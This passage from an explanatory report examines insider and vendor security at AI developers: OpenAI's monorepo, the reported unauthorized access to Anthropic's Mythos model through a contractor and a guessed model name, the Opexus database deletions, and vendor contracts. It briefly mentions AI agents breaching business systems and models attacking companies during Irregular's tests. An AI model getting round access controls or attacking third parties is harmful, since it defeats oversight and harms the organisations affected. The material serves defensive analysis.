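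OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo excludes some of its code, its model weights and other critical details of its models. The company and one of the five people also said it had restricted access to sensitive work. These accounts can all be true, since a company can keep most of its code in one place and its most valuable code elsewhere. If OpenAI is right, someone with access to the monorepo could not have copied a model from it, but might still have learned a good deal about what the company was building.

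The complaints came from OpenAI's employees, and it is unclear how many contractors could read the monorepo. But any contractor with access would have seen the same projects as everyone else, and so would anyone who stole that contractor's login.

A monorepo's size used to give it some protection, because a stranger could spend weeks looking for anything useful. AI agents can now search that much code quickly, and AI tools can do the same with documents. According to a court filing, the OpenAI engineer charged with planting a recorder used an AI tool for staff to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A company that gives contractors such a tool should limit its searches to files that the person asking could already open. It should also log the questions, which may reveal more about someone's intentions than a list of opened files.

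### The Claude Mythos access

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that they could improve their security before a wider release. About two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it.

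#### What Bloomberg reported and what Anthropic said

Bloomberg relied on documents and a person who asked not to be named. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The screenshots and demonstration are good evidence that the group could use Mythos, but not of how it got in.

Bloomberg reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some access through that job. The group then made an "educated guess" about the model's online address, based on the format Anthropic used for other models (Hackread, *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach*). Bloomberg also reported that the group knew about Anthropic's past practices partly from data that hackers had stolen from Mercor (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked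 Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for hacking, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. In these statements it did not name the vendor or confirm the contractor's role, the guess or the link to Mercor. How reassuring the lack of evidence is depends partly on who kept the vendor environment's logs and how complete they were.

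Some later articles claim more than either source supports. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the contractor's employee broke into a protected environment and then let colleagues in. Bloomberg's account, as other outlets relay it, describes members of an online forum, who were not necessarily colleagues.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation, so it is still unclear which vendor was involved, when the group lost access, and whether Anthropic accepts Bloomberg's explanation.

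#### How a guess could be enough

A program that uses a hosted model normally sends the server the model's name and a key that identifies the account. The server has to check that the key is genuine (authentication) and that the account may use that model (authorisation). If the authorisation check works, guessing a model's name should not be enough to gain access to it.

Shane Fry, chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, said the group had reportedly got in "by just changing a model name" (Underhill, 2026, *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*). If so, there are two likely explanations. The server may not have checked whether the contractor's account was entitled to Mythos, which would be a software fault. Or Anthropic may have granted Mythos to the vendor's whole environment because some people there needed it, probably to save time. The server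 would then have been following rules that were too broad.

The table matches each reported step to a control that could have stopped it. The controls are partly based on Underhill's general recommendations, and their likely effects are inferred from an incomplete account.

| Reported step | Control | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked Mercor data reveals Anthropic's habits | Treat the old naming scheme as public and change it | Someone inside may still see the new names |
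| The group guesses the model's address | Random names that follow no pattern | Names also leak through logs and screenshots |
| A contractor's access lets others in | A login tied to one person's hardware key and an approved computer | A willing contractor can still run prompts for friends |
| The access works on Mythos | Permission for each person and each model, with refusal as the default | Somebody has to keep the list accurate |
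| The group uses the model for two weeks | An alert when an account first uses a restricted model | Somebody has to follow it up the same day |
| Access reportedly continues after discovery | Suspend the whole vendor environment, then restore people one at a time | Honest contractors lose working time |

Permission checks for each person and model are the control to fix first, because they would have made the leaked names useless. Random names are also worth using because they take almost no effort, but they are a poor substitute for permission checks. Mercor confirmed its breach only about a week before the Mythos announcement, so Anthropic had little time to work out what the thieves might have learned and rename anything.

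Monitoring prompts would probably not have caught the group. Tom's Hardware reports that its members stuck to simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid Anthropic's attention. An alert based on who was using the model would not have depended on what they typed.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He is right that a limited release can still involve very many people. But the reported route went through an Anthropic contractor, so a shorter list of partner companies might have made no difference. The online forum that breached the model reportedly had a member with inside access, so Lindner's conclusion that China must already have breached it too doesn't follow.

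### Why an account outlives the job

When an employee resigns, the developer's payroll system records a last day, and many companies use that record to close the person's accounts automatically. A contractor's departure creates no such record at the developer, because the contractor is on the vendor's payroll. The developer receives an invoice for hours or finished tasks, which may not name the workers.

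When a vendor's worker leaves, the vendor knows before the developer does and has little reason to report it quickly. It may send the developer a list of leavers once a month, or hand the old login to the worker's replacement to avoid waiting for a new one. A subcontractor adds a further delay, because it has to tell the vendor before the vendor can tell the developer. Workers also move between clients without leaving the vendor. An annotator who switches from OpenAI's project to Google's is still trusted by the vendor and may still be able to open OpenAI's instructions.

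Closing the account may not end the person's access either.

| What remains | Why it still works | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Open sessions | A browser may stay logged in until a temporary pass expires | End every session when closing the account |
| Software keys | A key may belong to a project instead of a person | Record who has seen each key and replace it when they leave |
| Shared logins | A former worker may remember the password | Change it for everybody |
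| Shared links and chat channels | They may be tied to a private email address | Require the developer's own login |
| Laptops and badges | The person has them at home | Lock and cancel them remotely, then collect them |
| Downloaded files | They need no login | Prevent the download, since deletion is hard to prove |

Keys are often the hardest form of access to revoke, because replacing one can break any program that uses it. An engineer who doesn't know which programs use a key may leave it in place. Short lifetimes help because programs must then be able to accept a new key every few hours or days, which makes replacement routine.

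### The arithmetic of delay

The number of departed workers with live accounts is the number who leave each day multiplied by the average delay, in days, before the developer removes them. Suppose a developer has 10,000 contractors and replaces all of them over a year. About 27.4 leave each day. With an average delay of five days, the number of former workers who can still log in at any moment is

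(10,000 ÷ 365) × 5 ≈ 137.

That is about 1.4% of the workforce. Annotation projects can end within days, so real turnover could be much higher. If a new person filled each place every four months, the number would be about 411.

A few long delays can account for most of the average. Suppose the developer closes 95% of accounts one day after the person leaves and forgets the other 5% for 81 days. The average is still five days and the total is still 137 accounts, but 111 of them are accounts the developer forgot. Closing the other 95% instantly would remove only 26.

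Automatic expiry does much better in this example, and nobody has to work faster. If every account closes after 30 days unless a sponsor renews it, and sponsors don't renew the accounts of people who have left, a forgotten account lasts about 15 days on average. The total falls from 137 to about 47.

Most of those 137 people will never log in again, but a developer can still use the number to measure how many unattended accounts an attacker could take over, since former workers are unlikely to notice or report strange activity there. Five days is also a long time for an attacker. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes AI agents that reportedly got into the company's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours.

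The calculation is least useful for hostile dismissals, because a single worker can do serious damage even in a short delay. With an average delay of one hour, the developer in this example would have only about one departed worker with a live account at any moment. But at the software company Opexus, one dismissed worker deleted about 96 databases in less than an hour.

### Opexus: one account closed, one left open

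Opexus, based in Washington, supplies software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stores data for some of them. Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked there as engineers, which made them outsiders to the agencies whose records they handled.

Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to crimes that included hacking. Opexus told CyberScoop (*Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*) that its checks covered seven years, so the convictions, which were more than eight years old, fell outside them. A client found out before Opexus did. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025) reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, ran its own check when Opexus proposed to put Sohaib on the agency's work, then warned Opexus about both brothers.

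Opexus dismissed them in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) sets out what happened next.

| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus has dismissed both brothers and disables Sohaib's network connection and Windows account |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb connects and tells him so |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database and deletes it |
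| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs |
| 5:52 p.m. | About 96 databases are gone |
| 6:22–6:28 p.m. | He copies about 1,805 files from his work laptop to a USB drive |

In those 56 minutes Muneeb deleted a database every 35 seconds on average. Accounts of the timing differ slightly. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated the breach, found that he started while still on the call, and counted fewer than 40 deleted databases. The Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* puts the deletions at "several hours", which conflicts with the indictment's more precise times. All the accounts agree that his access still worked after Opexus decided to dismiss him.

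Opexus could cut off a dismissed worker immediately, since it did so with Sohaib, but it failed to do the same for his brother, who was dismissed in the same meeting. The company admitted that it had not handled the dismissals appropriately and said it had retrained its human resources staff. A more reliable fix would be a single command that closes every account on a list. Someone would run it as the meeting begins and confirm that it worked before anyone delivers the news. Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate HELP Committee (2026), wrote to Opexus a year later to ask why it had not removed the brothers' access immediately and what safeguards it had against mass deletion.

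Even a current employee should not be able to delete 96 databases alone. Requiring a second person to approve deletions of live data would have stopped Muneeb even though his account was still open, and it would also protect against a tired engineer's mistake. Opexus's own investigation found that some of the data was permanently lost.

Closing the account would not have prevented everything. The 1,805 files were already on Muneeb's laptop when Opexus dismissed him, so he could copy them without a connection. According to the indictment, somebody wiped both brothers' work laptops three days after the dismissal, and Muneeb drove to Texas on 24 February with a government identity card. He had also transferred about 5,400 usernames and passwords from Opexus's network. He is also accused in the indictment of using a victim's airline miles to book a ticket that December, more than nine months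 after he lost his job.

On 1 February, more than two weeks before the dismissals, Sohaib searched a government database for one person's password and gave it to his brother, who used it to get into that person's email. Mandiant's investigation had found no malicious activity by the brothers beyond the 18 February incident, according to Claims Journal. A single database query by an engineer who works with databases is easy to overlook. Opexus could have prevented this misuse by not storing passwords in readable form.

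After his dismissal, Sohaib emailed dozens of federal employees and claimed that everyone at Opexus used the same username and password for the databases. The claim may be false, since he had a motive to embarrass the company. If it was true, disabling his network connection mattered more than disabling his Windows account, because he would still know the shared password but could not use it without a connection to the database.

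Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegally possessing firearms, for which he faces up to 21 years in prison. The court had planned to sentence him on 9 September, but by July the Department of Justice's page for victims, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, listed a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 as the next court date.

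### What tight scoping costs

Requests for extra access take time. If 10,000 contractors each make two requests a year, and each request takes half a working day, they lose 10,000 working days in total. That equals the time of about 45 full-time workers, or less than half a percent of that workforce. The average is tolerable, but delays tend to come at the worst times, such as the night before a release, when the only person who can approve the request is asleep.

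Competition makes developers less willing to accept even small delays. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. Adding controls later also takes a lot of staff time. One of AsiaOne's sources said OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August 2026 to improve its security infrastructure. It is unclear how much of that work concerns the monorepo.

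Narrow access can also make the work worse. Annotators who see only their own tasks may apply different standards from one another without knowing it. A programmer who changes a shared function needs to know which other programs rely on it, and these are easy to find in a monorepo but harder to find if the programmer can see only part of it. An external evaluator's access can expire before they have followed up on an odd result.

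Developers can avoid some of the drawbacks of restricting access. An automated system can test a contractor's change to one component against the rest of the code and report which tests fail, so the contractor doesn't have to read that code. Developers can also choose a set of worked examples for annotators to share, instead of giving them a folder with everyone's tasks.

Access rules that are too strict can lead contractors to work around them. A contractor who waits two days for an account will be tempted to borrow a colleague's, and one who loses access every evening may download files to keep working. Either workaround leaves the developer worse off than a slightly broader permission would have. Developers should therefore measure how long access requests take, and treat a rise in borrowed logins as a sign that the approval process is too slow.

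In an emergency, the system can let a contractor open additional files immediately, provided it alerts the sponsor at once and withdraws the permission after a few hours. This would suit an engineer repairing a broken service at night, but it would be unsafe for access to model weights or permission to delete live databases, because the alert would come too late to prevent the damage.

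## Vendor contracts and vendor risk programmes

A developer can close its own accounts and read its own logs, but it needs a vendor's agreement to control what happens on the vendor's systems. Large companies therefore run vendor risk programmes, which are routines for deciding which vendors to trust, with what, and for how long. They write those decisions into their vendor contracts as binding duties.

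### How a developer chooses and checks a vendor

Version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework, published in 2024 by the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual order of a vendor risk programme. A company ranks its suppliers by importance, investigates each one before signing, writes security requirements into the contract, keeps monitoring the supplier, and plans for the end of the relationship. The table divides this into the steps a developer would normally take.

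| Step | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by sensitivity | Which vendors need close attention | Access that grows later, and data that looks harmless |
| Questionnaire | What the vendor will state in writing | Whether the answers are true |
| SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate | An outsider examined some of the controls | Anything outside the scope the vendor chose |
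| Penetration test | Whether hired hackers could get in that week | Bribery, and flaws that appear afterwards |
| Continuing review | What has changed since signing | Events between reviews |
| Exit | Known accounts and copies are gone | Copies nobody recorded |

Purchasing departments tend to rank vendors by spending, which is a poor guide to security risk. A small firm that earns $50,000 for grading a pre-release model can leak far more than a landlord who earns millions in rent. It is better to rank vendors by the most damaging thing one of their workers could take, and to repeat the ranking when the work changes. P-SSCRM's *G.3 Manage suppliers*, part of a public list of supply-chain controls, also recommends separating duties in purchasing to make collusion harder. For example, the manager who wants to hire a vendor should not also approve its security.

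Questionnaires are cheap, and they quickly rule out vendors that can't answer basic questions. But every vendor has a reason to give reassuring answers. In a 2020 survey of risk managers by RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, 84% used questionnaires and only about a third believed the answers. RiskRecon had a commercial interest in this result because it sells a competing product, security ratings. There seems to be no good public evidence that questionnaire answers predict breaches. The answers are still worth having if the contract lets the developer terminate it over a false one.

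There is better evidence for ratings, which companies calculate from what is visible on the internet. In 2015 Yang Liu and colleagues trained a program on 258 external signs of poor security, such as badly configured servers and spam coming from a company's network. It identified about 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. Suppose a developer has 200 vendors, 10 of which will have a breach next year. At those rates, the program would correctly flag 9 vendors and wrongly flag 19, so about a third of its warnings would be right. Such warnings are useful for deciding which vendors to inspect first, but they are too weak a basis for dropping a vendor and can't detect a worker who is about to take a bribe.

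In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on controls that the vendor describes. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has an organised system for managing security risks. The vendor chooses which parts of its business to include for either one, and a SOC 2 report may leave out the vendor's subcontractors.

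Auditors also work from samples. If a vendor has forgotten to close the accounts of 2% of its 1,000 leavers, an auditor who checks 25 leavers has about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of finding nothing wrong.

OpenAI's standard supplier terms, *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), require an independent audit every year against a standard such as SOC 2 Type 2 or ISO 27001. Suppliers of online services must also pay for yearly penetration tests that include their internal corporate networks. They must then fix serious flaws that affect OpenAI's data within 60 days or promptly explain the remaining risk. This deadline is generous, since Verizon found a median fix time of 43 days even for flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

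### The Mixpanel breach

In November 2025 OpenAI lost customer data through a vendor that most companies would have ranked as low risk. The vendor, Mixpanel, tracked use of the website for OpenAI's API, which is mainly for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025), hackers got into some of Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message, and Mixpanel detected the intrusion on 8 November.

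OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that the attacker may have taken names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, referring websites and account identifiers. The attacker got no chats, passwords, payment details or API keys. In December OpenAI added that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users, including people who had contacted its help centre.

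The direct harm was small, but attackers can use the data as a phishing list. Many people on it hold keys to their employers' OpenAI accounts, and a phishing message is more convincing if it quotes the recipient's real account identifier. OpenAI warned users to expect such messages.

OpenAI could have reduced the damage most easily by sending Mixpanel less data, which would have helped even if Mixpanel's security had been no better. Measuring how people use a website requires telling visitors apart, and a random number can do this as well as a name and email address.

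OpenAI says Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and sent it the affected dataset on 25 November, 16 days later. Mixpanel had told OpenAI earlier that it was investigating, but OpenAI does not say when. OpenAI's standard terms require notice within 48 hours, but a vendor can meet that deadline with a message containing almost no information. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider reviews of its vendors and promised stricter security requirements for all of them.

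### Two sets of terms

OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) sets stricter terms for companies that provide services such as consulting and technical support to OpenAI or its customers. The table compares these terms with the 2025 terms for suppliers in general.

| Subject | Suppliers in general, June 2025 | Professional services, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a security incident | 48 hours | 24 hours |
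| Who does the work | A current list of people with access to systems | A staffing plan 15 days ahead, updated within 24 hours of any change |
| Identity | The supplier verifies it | The supplier verifies it to NIST's highest level |
| Background check | Where the law allows | Jobs, education and seven years of criminal records, where the law allows |
| Leavers | Accounts closed within one business day | The same, plus notice within two hours if OpenAI or its customer controls the account |
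| Subcontractors | Must accept terms at least as strict | Also need OpenAI's written approval |
| Work for another AI lab | No specific rule | No similar work at the same time without approval |

Developers often don't know when a vendor's worker has left, and the staffing plan and the two-hour notice address this. NIST's highest identity level requires a trained person to check the applicant's identity directly and record a biometric such as a face or fingerprint. This would make it harder for a stranger to take over the job later, but only if someone compares the worker with the record.

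Both sets of terms exclude workers in sanctioned countries, places with the US government's strongest travel warning, and war zones. A North Korean worker using a laptop farm would appear to be in the United States, so OpenAI's right to run its own checks on suppliers' workers probably gives more protection than these exclusions.

### What makes each clause enforceable

A confidentiality clause works best when each worker has personally signed it and the developer can show that it treated the information as secret. US trade-secret law protects only owners who took reasonable measures, so a company that left its instructions in a public Google Doc would have a weak case. The clause also must not stop people from reporting wrongdoing. OpenAI's Supplier Code of Conduct (2026) forbids suppliers from discouraging reports to OpenAI or the authorities, and instructs them to open reporting channels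 to subcontracted and platform workers.

A flow-down clause requires the vendor to impose its own contractual duties on its subcontractors. If a subcontractor breaks them, the developer usually has to sue the vendor, because it has no contract with the subcontractor. OpenAI's data-processing terms (2023) address this by making the supplier fully liable for what subcontractors do with OpenAI's data. The terms also give OpenAI 30 days' notice of each new subcontractor that will handle its data and a right to object for any reason, though these are useful only if someone at OpenAI reads the notices.

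OpenAI's 2025 supplier terms let it review a supplier's records and premises on reasonable notice, during the contract and for a year afterwards. Its 2023 data terms allow audits in narrower circumstances, such as a legal requirement or a reasonable belief that the supplier has broken the agreement, and the data terms prevail if the two conflict. A supplier that wanted to avoid an inspection could argue that the narrower terms apply. Amazon's vendor security policy (2024) avoids this problem by telling suppliers to follow whichever requirement protects Amazon's information better.

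The deadline in a breach-notice clause runs from when the vendor becomes aware of an incident, so a vendor with poor monitoring can comply and still tell its client months after it happened. The contract therefore has to require monitoring as well.

These clauses can also stop a vendor from warning others. Under the 2026 terms, a supplier may not tell third parties about an incident involving OpenAI's systems or confidential data unless OpenAI directs it to or the law requires it. The 2023 terms allow a supplier to warn another customer whose own information is involved, provided it does not identify OpenAI. If Irregular's contracts had similar clauses, it might have needed one client's permission to tell another about a fault. Confidentiality terms should make an exception for faults in environments that several clients share.

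The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to ask whether their contracts require notice when an incident starts in a vendor's environment and reaches theirs, even if they have no relationship with that vendor. The companies that models attacked during Irregular's tests had no such contract.

Staffing limits create a legal risk, because the more closely a developer chooses, trains and supervises a vendor's workers, the easier it is for those workers to claim that the developer is their employer. Microsoft agreed in 2000 to pay about $97 million to settle lawsuits by long-term temporary workers who said it had wrongly denied them employee benefits. Companies learned to keep agency staff at a distance, which is bad for security because managers know less about the people using their systems.

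OpenAI's 2023 terms require a supplier to delete or return all of OpenAI's data when the contract ends and certify that it has done so. The certificate makes it easier to penalise a supplier that lied, but does not prove that no copy survives. The 2025 terms let backups remain until the supplier's normal deletion date. The 2026 terms weaken the deletion requirement further by making the supplier keep confidential data for seven years unless the parties agree otherwise, although data belonging to OpenAI's customers follows a separate plan. Keeping old records may help in a dispute, but it also prolongs the risk that someone will steal them.

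### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Meta's investment in Scale AI in June 2025 created a conflict of interest after Scale's clients had already signed their contracts. Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work but kept a seat on Scale's board. Google, which Reuters reported had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, began preparing to move its work elsewhere, and other clients also pulled back.

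Many contracts let a client leave if control of its vendor changes, but they often define a change of control as the sale of more than half of the shares or votes. A 49% stake without votes would not meet that definition. A better clause would apply when a named competitor buys any significant stake or hires the vendor's senior managers. OpenAI's current code requires suppliers to disclose and manage actual or potential conflicts of interest, which should cover such a deal. But the code sets no deadline for disclosure, and a company negotiating a secret investment will want to wait.

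Scale said it remained committed to protecting customers' data. It could keep Meta out of their files, but Wang had known the business for years and would naturally remember which kinds of data Scale's largest clients were buying. His duty of confidentiality presumably continued at Meta. A rival would struggle to prove he had broken it, because Meta could have many innocent reasons for buying more of a particular kind of data.

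Leaving quickly was probably the clients' best protection, since it at least kept their future plans from Scale. They could do so because other vendors wanted the work. A developer that depends on one vendor should keep a second under contract, even if it costs more, and practise moving a project between the two.

Sudden departures also create security problems at the vendor. In July 2025 Scale dismissed about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and ended its work with about 500 contractors. Each may have had access that needed to be revoked and a reason to be angry.

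### When money is no remedy

OpenAI's terms require suppliers to reimburse the cost of notifying people, running call centres and monitoring victims' credit when a breach is the supplier's fault. This suits the theft of user data but not the theft of a training method, where the harm is the progress a competitor makes with it.

The reimbursement is also subject to the liability limits in each supplier's agreement, which OpenAI does not publish. Vendors often limit their liability to about a year's fees. Under such a limit, a developer that paid a vendor $5 million a year would recover at most that amount if the vendor leaked a method that had cost $100 million to develop, or 5% of the development cost. Clorox's claim against Cognizant shows how far losses can exceed the cost of a help desk. Insurance helps with the costs of responding to a breach, but policies usually exclude the value of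 lost trade secrets.

Suing a freelancer is almost pointless. Someone who earns $45 an hour would have to work full-time for about 11 years, with no expenses, to pay damages of $1 million. The developer can seek a court order to stop the person using or sharing the secret, which is worthwhile if they still have the only copy but won't help if the file is already on a criminal forum.

Large vendors can pay more in damages, but they can also refuse unlimited liability. Mercor said its revenue doubled in the months after its breach, even as contractors sued it, so few of its clients seem to have been willing to leave. A developer dealing with such a vendor might get further by holding back part of each payment until the vendor passes an inspection. The developer can do this without going to court, and it gives the vendor a reason to cooperate before anything goes wrong.

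### What the rules require

The main rules concentrate on unreleased model weights. They do much less to protect annotation instructions and other know-how that vendors hold.

| Rule | Duty concerning outsiders | Deadline for reporting stolen weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Background checks on contractors who could reach unreleased weights | Five days | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act |
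| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers securing weights from "internal or external parties" | 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, described "in detail" | 72 hours, on the same condition | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| NIST guidance | Rank, check, monitor and plan the exit of suppliers | None | Voluntary for most private companies |

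The EU's rules are the most specific. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies background checks to employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who manage the systems that control access to them. This could include a cloud administrator but would not normally include an annotator. A separate measure covers annotators' work by requiring developers to check training data for signs of tampering. External evaluators must have "appropriate" security protocols, and developers should test the integrity of their personnel from time to time.

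Developers that sign the Code can replace most of the listed security measures with others that achieve the same purpose, if they justify the change. The security duties also stop applying to a model once a more capable one is free to download. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may prove compliance with the AI Act in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Meta declined to sign the Code.

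California's SB 53 (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers of these models must publish and follow a safety framework if their revenue is above $500 million. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum level of protection and does not mention background checks. Its whistleblower protections cover certain employees but not contractors, who may be the first to notice a problem at a vendor.

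In California, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, or leads to a catastrophe as the law defines it. The developer would therefore have nothing to report under this law until the harm occurred, and by then many people could have the stolen copy. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition, but its deadline starts as soon as the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred.

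According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, California can seek up to $1 million per violation, while New York can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These sums are trivial for companies of this size, so bad publicity may deter them more.

New York could still add rules for vendors. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act gives broad rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's financial regulator. That regulator already requires banks and insurers to have written policies on their vendors' security, and it could use that requirement as a model.

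NIST's supply-chain guide, Special Publication 800-161, recommends that main contractors pass security requirements down to their subcontractors. SB 53 gives such guidance some indirect force because a developer's framework must explain how the company incorporates national standards. The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* asks developers to investigate any external provider they choose to work with, but uses the weaker word "should" for making sure the provider follows the code.

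### What developers promise in public

Developers' 2025 safety frameworks contained little about contractors. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required the company to document how its models would stay secure in a partner's environment, but did not commit it to stopping sophisticated insiders who already had access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework borrowed RAND's security levels, which include insiders from SL3 upwards, but set no rules for vendors' staff. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, only a core research team would have access to a high-risk model, a rule that would exclude most outsiders if Meta followed it.

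The detailed promises are in supplier contracts and in rules for particular kinds of vendor, such as those Anthropic wrote for outside testers after the Irregular incidents. As written, OpenAI's 2026 terms are stricter about outsourced staff than the EU Code because they require checks on everyone assigned to the work, not only people who could access the weights. But the terms bind the supplier and only OpenAI can enforce them, so nobody outside the two companies will know if OpenAI never asks for the staffing plan.

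SB 53 may encourage developers to keep their frameworks vague about vendors. A developer can face a penalty if its framework promises to vet every vendor's staff and it fails to do so. It can avoid that risk by putting the requirement in its vendor contracts instead, which makes the vendor answerable for any failure. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring developers to publish a summary of their vendor terms and report how often they check that vendors comply.
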